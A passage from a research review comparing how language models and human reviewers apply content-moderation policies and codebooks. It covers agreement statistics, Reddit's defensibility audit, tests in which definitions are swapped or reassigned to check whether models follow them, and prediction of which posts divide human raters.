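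| Comment | Automated system | Professional reviewer | Users who would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech 1 | publish | block | 58% |
| Hate speech 2 | hold | publish | 50% |
| Doxxing 1 | publish | block | 78% |
| Doxxing 2 | publish | publish | 91% |
| Sexually explicit 1 | publish | block | 67% |
| Sexually explicit 2 | publish | publish | 45% |
| Personal attack 1 | hold | block | 56% |
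| Personal attack 2 | publish | publish | 83% |
| Violence 1 | hold | block | 51% |
| Violence 2 | publish | publish | 82% |

The system and the reviewers differed on four of the ten comments, including both examples of hate speech. The system was more lenient in three of the four. They agreed on 60% of the comments, but chance alone would have produced 50%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.20.

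Users agreed with the automated system on 64.7% of decisions and with the reviewers on 54.3%. This is weak evidence that the system shares the users' judgment, because publishing all ten comments would have matched the users on 66.1% of their decisions. The system's advantage over the reviewers probably comes from publishing more. The users' reasons also suggest that they tolerate more incivility than the reviewers do. In 35% of decisions to publish, they conceded that the comment was uncivil but thought removing it would go too far.

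This comparison is a poor test of how a model applies a written policy, even though the reviewers were trained. OpenWeb's system combines several signals, including toxicity scores from Google's Perspective API, and the article doesn't describe a policy text that both the system and the reviewers used. The system's decision to publish a comment is also provisional, because a person checks it later. Only one reviewer decided each case, and another might have agreed with the system. Two comments per category are too few to establish that hate speech is harder for the system than violence.

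### The letter of a rule and its purpose

The best evidence suggests that language models weigh the letter and spirit of a rule much as ordinary people do, although people are sometimes thought to follow the spirit and machines the letter.

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) uses cases like the following. An apartment bans wearing shoes inside to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the text of the rule without defeating its purpose, while a visitor with filthy bare feet follows the text but defeats the purpose. Dirty boots and clean bare feet are easy cases because the rule's text and purpose lead to the same verdict.

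The researchers used such sets of four cases for rules about shoes, dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) read the same cases and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Half of the cases came from an earlier published study, which the models might have memorised, so the researchers wrote a matching set that did not exist when the models were trained.

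Text and purpose both affected the ratings given by people and by every model. In the published cases, breaking the text raised people's ratings by an estimated 3.1 points and the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points. In the new cases, it raised people's ratings by 2.8 points and the models' by 2.6 to 3.5. The models were therefore about as literal as people, or somewhat more so. People and models both gave the text less weight in the new cases, which the researchers had not expected. Repeating published answers would not by itself explain this shift in the models' ratings.

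A later experiment repeated the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3, using several wordings of the instructions. The researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 32 cases and correlated the models' averages with the people's. The median correlation was 0.91 and the lowest was 0.78.

Individual answers matched people's less well than these averages suggest, because the models' answers varied less. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the ratings for a single case averaged 1.16 among people, 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o. It was about 0.70 for Gemini and Llama, which was not statistically distinguishable from the human figure. The researchers had already adjusted each model's randomness to match the human spread as closely as they could. The newer models' answers also varied less than people's.

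A high correlation between averages can hide such a difference. If half of a group rates the new shoes 2 and the other half rates them 6, the average is 4. A model that always answers 4 matches that average but gives an answer that nobody in the group gave. Some narrowing is to be expected, because repeated runs of one model lack the differences between people. Even so, a platform that relied on a single model would get steady answers to the new-shoes case and might never learn that its users disagreed about it.

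Time also affected how people weighed the text against the purpose. In an earlier study used for comparison, people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the text, and people who had to answer within four seconds relied more on the purpose. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 gave the same answers whether the prompt told them to hurry or to reflect. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted in the same direction as people, although the instruction did not change how long it had to answer.

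These participants were members of the public judging one-sentence rules whose purpose the researchers had explained. A frontline reviewer at Meta has to follow the wording, as the child marriage case showed, and might decide without hesitation that the new shoes break the rule. If a model weighs a rule's purpose as heavily as an untrained person does, it will sometimes be more lenient and sometimes stricter than a trained reviewer applying the same text.

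### When models disagree with one another

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice between a model and a person. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on the same 1.3 million generated sentences: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, and Perspective API. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, and a hateful phrase, and some also included a call to exclude or harm the group.

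The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, an account of its own researchers' study, reports that the systems agreed more on statements about race, gender and sexual orientation than on statements about Christians or groups defined by education, class or interests. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to flag a sentence as hate speech.

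The study did not include human reviewers, so it can't show which system was closest to them or whether people would also disagree about statements on groups such as less educated people. The researchers said they were extending the work to human judgments. Artificial sentences leave out the context that makes real posts hard to judge, but they let the researchers change only the group mentioned.

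A small part of the set tested slurs in positive sentences that called the group great people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while the other systems tended to go by the overall sentiment. GPT-4o was one of the others, yet it did poorly on reclaimed slurs in Chance and Chang's test. The artificial sentences contained explicit praise. Real posts may be just as friendly in intent without any praise, and a model then has to work out the speaker's relation to the group.

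Majumdar and colleagues studied disagreements between models that had read the same policy. They asked models to justify their labels on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated, quoting the parts of the policy that supported each label. They divided the policy into 177 rules, ranked the rules by how often each model cited them, and compared the models' rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

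| Pair of models | Correlation when labels agreed | Correlation when labels differed |
|---|---|---|
| gemma4 and qwen3.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| gemma4 and gemini3.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Models that chose different labels also cited different rules. This is partly built into the method, because a model choosing between "porn" and "sexual" will naturally cite the definition of the label it chose. A model may also pick a rule to fit a label it has already chosen. The citations are more informative about disputes between "rude" and safe, where one model relied on the definition of "rude" and the other on its exceptions.

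Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute, but their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.27. For example, for a profane taunt about Christ that ended by insulting the reader, gemma4 chose "intolerance" and qwen3.5 chose "rude". One researcher accepted both labels and the other preferred gemma4's. But when gemma4 called a post "sexual" and qwen3.5 called it "porn", the researchers preferred gemma4's decision in 89% of cases, which suggests a mistake by qwen3.5 more than an open question. When the choice was between "rude" and safe, they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases.

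### How widely each pattern holds

The best-supported pattern is that models flag words that often appear in abuse, even when the writer means no harm. Chance and Chang found this with reclaimed slurs, Fasching and Lelkes with slurs in two of their seven systems, and Yue and Vance with the word "you". The two studies of slurs used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may handle slurs better. The finding about "you" covers much more recent models and several websites, but the evidence that it affects conversation trends comes from a single study and is clearest in that study's news comments.

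Disagreements over insults and hostility towards groups also recur among Bluesky's annotators, among models reading Bluesky's policy and among Reddit's moderators. Barnoy's two hate speech comments fit this pattern but add little evidence for it.

Models can be stricter or more lenient than people, depending on the system and the prompt. Haiku flagged about three times as many news comments as the crowd did, but OpenWeb's system let through comments that reviewers removed, and GPT-4o missed most of the harassment in the CoPE tests. Models generally flag fewer posts when their instructions include more detailed rules.

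The finding that models and people weigh text and purpose similarly comes from one research team's experiments, which covered 13 models, some of them recent. Nobody has yet shown that it holds for long platform policies or for trained reviewers. Nunes and colleagues, and Yue and Vance, gave untrained people and models the same text. Barnoy studied trained reviewers, but they and the models did not work from the same text. Until a study compares trained reviewers and models using the same text, it is hard to tell whether a model differs from reviewers because of how it reads a policy or because of what reviewers learn in training.

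## How much disagreement comes from model error, unclear rules or unwritten norms

Two research teams have tried to measure how much of the disagreement comes from each source. At Reddit, O'Herlihy and Català had a model check a model's moderation decisions against the written rules. Nakamura and colleagues gave people and models the same codebooks and checked whether they disagreed about the same texts. Both teams conclude that much of what looks like model error comes from other sources, but neither method can tell all of those sources apart.

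### Three levels of defensibility

A model scored against moderators' past decisions loses marks whenever it makes a different decision that the rules also allow. O'Herlihy and Català call this the "Agreement Trap". They ask instead whether someone could derive the model's decision from the rules, regardless of what the moderator decided.

- A decision is robustly defensible if a rule directly and clearly supports it. For example, the model removes a post telling members to climb the fence because nobody checks.
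- A decision is plausibly defensible if the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision. The model approves a post that reads "The ridge path is shut until May, though there's a gap in the fence by the car park."
- A decision is indefensible if no rule supports it, if the post complies with the rule cited against it, or if the reasoning relies on an idea that isn't in the rules. The model removes a post asking when the path will reopen.

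The auditing model assigns each decision a level. It receives the post, Reddit's sitewide rules, the community's own rules, a set of the community's past decisions and the decision to be checked. Before choosing a level, it has to set out its reasoning, cite a rule, weigh the past decisions and state whether the rules would also support the opposite decision. This order is meant to make the model choose a rule before it gives a verdict.

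The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions that the auditor places in either of the defensible levels. The Ambiguity Index is the share for which the auditor finds that the rules would also support the opposite decision. The researchers calculated both indices for a random sample of past decisions and for a sample with extra contested cases.

| | Random sample | Contested sample |
|---|---|---|
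| Decisions audited | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Missed removals classed as defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The model and the moderators disagreed 6,760 times in the contested sample. The auditor judged the model's decision indefensible in 1,311 of these cases (19.4%), which the researchers count as model error. It judged the model's decision defensible in the other 5,449 (80.6%). The researchers attribute these to policy ambiguity and to moderators applying unwritten norms, which they call "implicit norm enforcement", but they don't report how many cases belong to each.

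The paper emphasises a 33-point gap between F1 and the Defensibility Index in the contested sample. This overstates the difference, because F1 ignores posts that both the model and the moderator approved, while the index counts every decision. The model matched the moderators on 66% of the 19,899 decisions, so the gap is about 21 points when both measures count every decision.

### How far to trust the auditor

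The auditor, a small Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, determines which disagreements count as model error. In an analysis in the paper's appendix, the same model both made and audited the decisions, so it may have accepted reasoning that resembled its own. This bias would produce a high Defensibility Index, which is what O'Herlihy and Català found, although they argue that it would produce a low one. They have better evidence that the auditor uses the rules, since its ambiguity verdicts changed when they gave it more detailed versions of the same rules.

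In a survey, 121 respondents rated how defensible the decisions were in 30 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's assessments. With only 30 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The correlation also can't show whether the auditor draws the line between defensible and indefensible in the right place. If respondents had rated every decision as much harder to defend, the correlation would have been the same, but the share of disagreements counted as model error by their standard could have been far higher than 19.4%.

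In the contested sample, the auditor also classed as indefensible about 9% of the decisions on which the model and the moderator agreed. O'Herlihy and Català read these as cases where both had departed from the rules. Some may instead be the auditor's mistakes, and it would presumably make similar mistakes when the model and the moderator disagree, so the 19.4% could include many false alarms.

The auditor's treatment of approvals creates a bias in the opposite direction. Most rules say what members may not post, so a model can justify an approval by finding no violation, but it needs a supporting rule to justify a removal. If a moderator removes the post about the gap in the fence and the model approves it, the auditor will class the approval as defensible unless the rule clearly forbids the post. A model that approved everything would miss every post that moderators removed, yet many of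 those approvals would probably count as defensible. In a separate test with deliberately flawed reasoning, all 39 cases that got past the researchers' checks were approvals of posts that moderators had removed.

The paper gives 80.6% both as the share of all disagreements that were defensible and as the share of missed removals that were defensible. If both figures are right, the same share of wrongful removals must also have been defensible, which is hard to reconcile with how the audit works. One of the figures may be mislabelled.

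### What the ambiguity check picks up

The auditor's question about the opposite decision could have distinguished ambiguous rules from unwritten norms. If the rules support both the model's decision and the moderator's, they are ambiguous. If they support only the model's, the moderator either followed an unwritten norm or made a mistake.

Checking whether the rules also support the opposite decision doesn't reliably separate unclear rules from model error. In the random sample, the auditor found such support in only about 60% of the plausibly defensible cases, although it had classed the rules as ambiguous in all of them. It found such support in 86% to 91% of the indefensible cases. There the check is detecting the model's mistakes, because when a decision is wrong, the opposite decision is usually right. About 30% of the cases the check flagged as ambiguous in that sample were decisions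 the auditor considered indefensible.

The researchers also sorted 270 communities into three groups by their scores. The 40 communities in the "Policy Gaps" group averaged 67.7% on the Defensibility Index and 36.0% on the Ambiguity Index. If the check flagged indefensible decisions there as often as in the random sample, mistakes alone would account for about 28 of the 36 points. Many of these communities may have clear rules that the model applies badly.

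The published totals still allow a rough estimate of how the 5,449 defensible disagreements divide. The auditor flagged about 4,950 decisions in the contested sample as ambiguous. If it flagged indefensible decisions there at the same rate as in the random sample, about 2,200 of those flags were on indefensible decisions and about 2,750 on defensible ones. Even if all 2,750 were on disagreements, they would cover only about half of the 5,449. In the other half, according to the auditor, the rules supported only the model's decision. Those disagreements could come from unwritten norms, but they could also come from moderators' mistakes, which the researchers' scheme leaves out.

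### The same codebook for people and models

Nakamura and colleagues compared several people with several models, which avoids the need for an auditor. They took one yes-or-no classification from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue. For each study, they drew 100 texts at random. Three Ph.D. students trained in political science and 13 models labelled the texts independently.

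The table below compares the seven tasks on which the coders agreed more with the seven on which they agreed less. The alpha ranges for models exclude Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The last two columns are averages over all 13 models.

| | Alpha between coders | Alpha between models and coders | Agreement where two coders agree | Agreement where two coders differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
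| More reliable tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Less reliable tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Agreement between coders, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches. On the less reliable tasks, the models agreed with the coders at least as well as the coders agreed with one another.

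For the last two columns, the researchers set one coder aside, checked whether the other two agreed on a text, and measured how often the models matched the coder they had set aside. They repeated this for each coder. When two coders give different answers to a yes-or-no question, the third must agree with one of them and so is in the majority. The 0.66 therefore means that the models agreed with the majority about two thirds of the time on texts that divided the coders. On those texts, they would have matched a randomly chosen coder only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

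The models also disagreed with one another more on these texts. The researchers measured this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the more reliable tasks, the score averaged 0.075 when the coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. Two dissenting models out of 13 would give a score of 0.26, so the models usually still mostly agreed when the coders were split. The models may have shared a reading that some of the coders did not.

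Specialists also disagreed more on the texts that models disagreed on. Five political scientists who work on the subjects of two of the studies each labelled 20 texts, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% of the time on the other ten.

### How much falls on texts that divide people

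These averages also give a rough breakdown of the disagreements between models and coders. On the more reliable tasks, any two coders agreed on about 87% of the texts. When the three coders split, two of the three pairs disagree, so they split on about 19% of the texts.

On those 19 texts, the average model disagreed with a randomly chosen coder about 45% of the time, or on nearly nine texts. On the 81 texts where the coders were unanimous, it disagreed with them about 7% of the time, or on about five. About 60% of the disagreements were therefore on texts that had divided the coders. For the less reliable tasks, the same calculation gives nearly three quarters. These results are approximate because they combine averages from studies that varied widely.

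Splits among three coders don't reliably separate ambiguous texts from model errors. If one reader in five would label a text differently, three coders will still agree on it about half the time, so some unanimous texts are open to dispute. Some splits also happen because a coder wasn't paying attention.

The codebooks may also have favoured the models, because GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models tested, helped to draft them from descriptions in the published articles. The researchers checked the drafts and repeated the experiment with the original codebooks from three other studies. Weaker models sometimes agreed less with the original annotators than the annotators did with each other, but the best models agreed about as much. On a task about nostalgia in politics, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 27B agreed with the original annotators at alphas of 0.54 and 0.57, compared with 0.56 among the annotators themselves.

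GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.64 and 0.67 against the published labels on BFRS, the dataset on violence in Pakistan whose codebook has the unusual definition of a riot. The three coders averaged 0.46. These scores are evidence against the view that capable models ignore an unfamiliar codebook, although the published labels may have been in the models' training data.

The experiment is less informative about platforms' reviewers. The coders had no training or practice round and were not allowed to discuss difficult cases, because discussion could have given them a shared reading that the models lacked. This made the comparison fair but removed most of the ways people learn unwritten norms. Nakamura and colleagues accept that trained coders would probably agree with one another more than theirs did. Their design can show whether models read a codebook as well as newcomers do, but a model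 that does may still decide differently from an experienced reviewer.

### Cases that lack a fact

Sometimes the rules are clear but a reader can't apply them because a fact is missing. A photo of a wound might break a platform's rules if someone posts it to shock people, but comply if it illustrates a first-aid lesson. Two labellers who agree about the rules could disagree about the photo because each has assumed a different purpose.

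In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 2,166 pairs of images and text from the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, covering nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury. The evidence settles the outcome in 918 of these cases, which the researchers call decidable. The other 1,248 are underdetermined, meaning that the outcome could change with the audience or the purpose of the post. The researchers removed cases in which experts couldn't settle what the policy meant, so unclear policy wording shouldn't be the reason a case is underdetermined.

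Models were asked to identify the type of each case. The table shows the share of each type that five of the models identified correctly, averaged over the three policy areas.

| Model | Decidable cases identified | Underdetermined cases identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53% | 78% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 91% |

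The three large commercial models usually treated a case as settled when a necessary fact was missing, while the two small open-weight models often asked for more information when they already had enough. Models were instructed not to answer "underdetermined" merely because some information could in theory be missing, which may have made some of them more likely to decide. Qwen3-VL-4B had the best overall score of any model, an F1 of 64.5% averaged over the two types, compared with 88.9% for human experts.

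Another weakness of the test is that models may be able to tell from the wording which cases are underdetermined, since a language model drafted descriptions that helped the researchers find images for them. GPT-5.4 scored 68.0% when it saw only the text of each case and 51.7% when it also saw the image.

A further task gives clearer evidence of model error. Lu and colleagues supplied the missing audience and purpose, so that every version of a case had one correct answer, and asked whether each post complied with the policy. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 of any model on the individual versions, 67.1%, compared with 91.5% for the experts. No model got every version of a case right more than 35.4% of the time, while the experts did so 84.2% of the time. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, called nearly everything a violation, whatever the audience or purpose.

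Models make many mistakes even when the policy is settled and the facts are available. But these cases deliberately test exceptions and changes of context, so error rates would be lower in ordinary traffic. The reference labels may also contain some errors shared by GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, which supplied provisional labels. Experts reviewed every case where those labels conflicted, but only a sample of 300 where they agreed.

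### Predicting which posts divide people

If platforms could predict from models' behaviour which posts people would disagree about, they could send those posts to human reviewers without first collecting several human opinions on each. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested this kind of prediction on 1,000 English comments from a hate speech dataset that keeps every annotator's rating.

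The researchers gave GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, five roles, each with its own focus: harm, context, community standards, free expression or the law. In each role, the model decided whether to keep or remove the comment and explained why. The researchers then measured how similar the five explanations were and whether at least four of the five decisions matched.

| The five roles gave | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
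|---|---|---|
| Different reasons, same decision | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar reasons, same decision | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different reasons, split decision | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar reasons, split decision | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about comments on which the roles gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that the roles interpret these comments similarly but weigh the considerations differently. In one example, a writer complains that "these people" are destroying everything "we built". The roles concerned with harm and community standards would remove the comment, while those concerned with free expression and the law would keep it. But the comment also doesn't make clear who "these people" are, so the disagreement may come from missing context.

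The signal is modestly useful. It had a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement, compared with 0.34 for a measure based only on how the five decisions split. When the researchers used it to identify the quarter of comments on which people disagreed most, it reached an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for that measure and about 0.40 for sending every comment to a reviewer. The roles split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so a platform that escalated every split would save little work.

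When the researchers gave all five copies of the model the same instructions, the advantage of looking at explanations disappeared. The method therefore depends on telling the model to argue from different priorities, and people on a platform may not disagree in those ways. The annotators were not professional moderators. The study doesn't investigate why they disagreed, but Wawer and Chudziak note that unclear comments, missing context and careless ratings could all have contributed.

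### One post through every source

To see what each method can distinguish, suppose the model approves the hiking forum's post about the gap in the fence and a moderator removes it. The log would look the same in each of the following situations, but only the first three match the explanations given earlier.

| What happened | Source of the disagreement | The audit of the model's approval | Three coders with only the rule and the post |
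|---|---|---|---|
| The rule doesn't say whether mentioning a way in counts as encouragement | Policy ambiguity | Defensible | Probably split |
| The rule also bans describing a way in, but the model goes by the usual meaning of "encouraging" | Model error | Indefensible | Side with the moderator |
| The rule bans only urging people to go, but moderators remove any mention of the gap because a hiker was badly hurt there | Unwritten norm | Defensible | Side with the model |
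| Earlier in the thread, the writer had invited members to meet at the gap, and only the moderator saw it | Missing fact | Defensible | Side with the model or split |
| The moderator misread the post as an invitation | Moderator's mistake | Defensible | Side with the model |

The audit produces the same result in four of the five situations, so Reddit's 80.6% is best read as the share of disagreements in which, according to one model, the written rules did not rule out the other model's decision. The figure doesn't show that the rules were unclear in those cases or that the moderators were following a norm.

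The three coders do better at separating ambiguity from model error, so the division in the 14 studies is more informative than Reddit's. But they can't reliably distinguish the last three situations. For that, a platform would need more information about the moderator's side. It could show the coders the whole thread, which would reveal a missing fact. It could also ask several other moderators separately for a decision and a reason, as in the earlier test for unwritten norms, to help determine whether the first moderator had applied a norm or made a mistake.

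Even this would not give a fixed percentage for each source, because the answer depends on whose readings the researchers collect. Suppose the forum's moderators disagree about the gap in the fence, then agree to remove such posts but never change the rule. A newcomer with only the rule would still find the case ambiguous, while the moderators would all decide it the same way. Disagreement classed as ambiguity in the 14 studies could therefore be classed as an unwritten norm on a platform with trained reviewers, even if the rule's text is the same.

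## Whether models follow the definitions they are given

In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, two models did well on the codebook about violence in Pakistan despite its unusual definition of a riot. This is good evidence that the models can do the task but weaker evidence that they used the definitions.

A model can follow a label's written definition or go by the usual meaning of the label's name, and a high score doesn't show which it did when both lead to the same answer. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with PLOVER, a scheme for coding who did what to whom in the news. If an Algerian activist stages a hunger strike against abuses by the security forces, both the definition and the usual meaning lead to "protest". If he only announces a hunger strike, the PLOVER label is "threaten", and if he ends one after negotiations, it is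 "yield". A model that goes by the usual meaning might answer "protest" all three times, and it would still score well on a test set made up mostly of reports like the first.

Researchers can separate the two routes by altering the codebook until they lead to different labels.

### The codebook tests

Much of this work goes back to seven tests that Halterman and Keith proposed in 2024 and later published in *Political Analysis*. Four of the tests can be run before anyone has labelled any documents. They check whether the model returns only labels that exist in the codebook, names the right label for a definition quoted verbatim, labels the codebook's own examples correctly, and gives the same answers when the categories are reordered. The other three need labelled documents. One replaces every label name with a neutral code such as LABEL_1, one shuffles the names among the definitions, and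 one adds an arbitrary exception to the codebook.

For the arbitrary exception, the researchers add a note to a category saying that it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they add a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both are present. To pass, it has to be right in all four combinations, with and without each addition. No model is likely to have learned from the web that a document about a riot stops counting as one if it mentions elephants, so a model that passes must have used the note.

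The codebooks came from real projects on protests in the United States (8 categories), political violence in Pakistan (12) and party manifestos (142). The four models, Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-7B, were small open-weight ones with 7 to 12 billion parameters. OLMo did so badly on the first four tests that the researchers dropped it. The other three did well on the simple recall tests, but all four models changed some answers when the order of the categories changed. Mistral-7B and Llama then took the three harder tests on the Pakistan codebook. Both did poorly on the elephant test and lost accuracy when the categories had neutral or shuffled names. In a separate check, Mistral did better with label names alone than with names plus definitions.

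He and colleagues ran versions of the order and naming tests on four models of similar size, using PLOVER. Reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21.2% of the answers, but accuracy hardly moved (0.619 before, 0.625 after), so the usual score would not have revealed the problem. With shuffled names, F1 fell to between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on the prompting method. A fuller codebook raised F1 under the normal names but did not help under shuffled ones. These low scores somewhat exaggerate the models' failure, because the altered prompts still contained some of the original names, including in the sample answers, which gave models some reason to keep using them.

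### Swapping two definitions

Suppose a codebook defines "protest" as a gathering against something and "rally" as a gathering in support of something, and a researcher swaps the two definitions. The researcher then asks a model to label a gathering of nurses who oppose the closure of a hospital ward. The model will answer "rally" if it uses the new definitions, but "protest" if it goes by the label names.

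Now suppose the model labelled 80 of 100 reports correctly before the swap. If it uses the definitions, it should get about 80 right again. If it ignores them, it repeats its old answers, and these are now right only on the 20 reports it used to get wrong. If it follows the definitions on a share q of the reports and the names on the rest, it scores

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

A score of 50% means that the model followed the definitions about half the time, but a score of 20% doesn't show that it followed them at all, because its earlier mistakes alone would produce that score.

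Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of "protest" and "rally" in the US protest codebase, where the two labels cover 87% of the reports. Mistral-7B's F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.35, which is about what a model that ignored the swap would get if F1 is treated as roughly the share of correct answers. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.65 to 0.47, so it probably followed the new definitions for some reports.

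### Reassigning every definition

In their main audit, Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a different label, then counted how often a model gave the label the definition now required, the dataset's original label, or neither. They used the same three codebooks, with the manifesto categories cut to 49. Each cell in the table shows the share of 200 documents on which the model followed the reassigned definition, then the share on which it kept the original label.

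| Model | US protests | Violence in Pakistan | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% / 56.0% | 6.0% / 15.5% | 3.0% / 28.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.0% / 45.5% | 18.0% / 32.5% | 7.0% / 31.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 17.5% / 29.0% | 4.0% / 8.5% | 2.5% / 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% / 57.0% | 24.5% / 45.0% | 0.0% / 49.5% |

On every codebook, every model kept the original label more often than it followed the definition. These figures come from a single reshuffling, and the result depends a good deal on which label gets which definition, so the researchers also tested Mistral-7B with ten reshufflings and 1,000 documents. It followed the definition on 10.8% of protest reports, 12.9% of violence reports and 3.2% of manifesto sentences. Picking one of the eight protest labels at random would have matched the definition 12.5% of the time.

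The reassigned definitions still had an effect. Mistral gave the original label on only 21% of the violence reports, less often than it would have if it had ignored the new definitions, since it normally scores an F1 of about 0.55 on that codebook. On 65% of the reports, its label matched neither the new definition nor the old one. The reassigned definitions seem to have disrupted Mistral's labeling without determining its answers.

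### What fine-tuning teaches

Halterman and Keith tried to improve weak scores by fine-tuning, training the model further on documents that people had already labelled. Mistral's F1, the usual measure, rose from 0.53 to 0.82 on the Pakistan codebook, from 0.65 to 0.72 on US protests and from 0.15 to 0.38 on manifestos.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether such gains come with closer attention to the definitions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each codebook, using 4,710 to 20,978 labelled documents, and repeated the ten reshufflings. All six fine-tuned models scored higher under the normal codebook. The table shows, in percentage points, how their behaviour changed under the reassigned codebook.

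| Model and codebook | Followed the definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, US protests | −3.9 | +10.8 |
| Mistral-7B, violence in Pakistan | −0.2 | +29.4 |
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | −0.1 | +7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, US protests | −3.0 | +9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, violence in Pakistan | +1.2 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, manifestos | +2.0 | +4.6 |

After fine-tuning, the models kept the original label more often in every case. Only Llama on manifestos became reliably more likely to follow the definition, and that gain was less than half the gain for the original label. The models had learned how the annotators labelled documents, which raises the score as long as the codebook stays the same. If a platform fine-tuned a model this way and then changed a rule, the model could keep enforcing the old one.

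The codebook in this training always gave the same labels, so the models could learn the labels without reading it. CoPE's training on contradictory policies removes that shortcut, but the audit did not include CoPE.

### Definitions against worked examples

Many people who use models for labelling add worked examples to the prompt. Mishra and colleagues used a program to find the labelled documents most similar to each new one and put 8, 10 or 20 of them in the prompt, depending on the codebook. On the violence reports, this raised Mistral's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77.

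Most of that gain did not require a language model, since a program that picked the most common label among the same 20 examples scored 0.76. The examples can also mislead the model. One test sentence, from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was about everyone benefiting as the economy improves. The correct label was "market regulation", but Mistral chose "economic growth", the label on the most similar example.

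To see whether definitions or examples have more influence, the researchers swapped two labels in the definitions, in the examples, or in both. The swapped labels were "protest" and "rally" for the protest reports, and "assassination" and "terrorism" for the violence reports. The label names always kept their usual form. The table gives F1 against the labels that the definitions in the prompt required, so a model that relied on the definitions would score about the same in every column.

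| Model and codebook | Nothing swapped | Only definitions swapped | Only examples swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, US protests | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B, violence in Pakistan | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, US protests | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, violence in Pakistan | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
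| Llama 3.3 70B, manifestos | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Scores were lowest when both the label names and the examples contradicted the definitions. They recovered, in most cases nearly completely, once the examples were relabelled to match the definitions. The manifesto scores changed less, partly because the two swapped labels covered only about 18% of the sentences.

When only the examples changed, the effect depended on the codebook. Among the violence reports that Llama 3.3 70B had given one of the two labels, 79% moved to the other label, against the definition and the usual meaning of the name. Only 9% of manifesto sentences did. Without the codebook in the prompt, 71% of those manifesto sentences moved, so including the codebook made the labels more stable. But the codebook supplied both the label names and the definitions, and the experiment doesn't show which of them kept the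 model from changing labels.

The names "protest" and "rally" affected the models' scores on the protest reports. With the definitions swapped and the examples unchanged, replacing them with neutral codes raised Mistral's score from 0.22 to 0.48 and Llama's from 0.28 to 0.45. On the violence reports, the same change added only about 0.03.

### A safety model that the policy could not steer

Llama Guard 4, which has a fixed list of harms, shows a similar effect with a real platform policy. On randomly chosen Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.14 when it applied its own list and 0.24 when they gave it Bluesky's full policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

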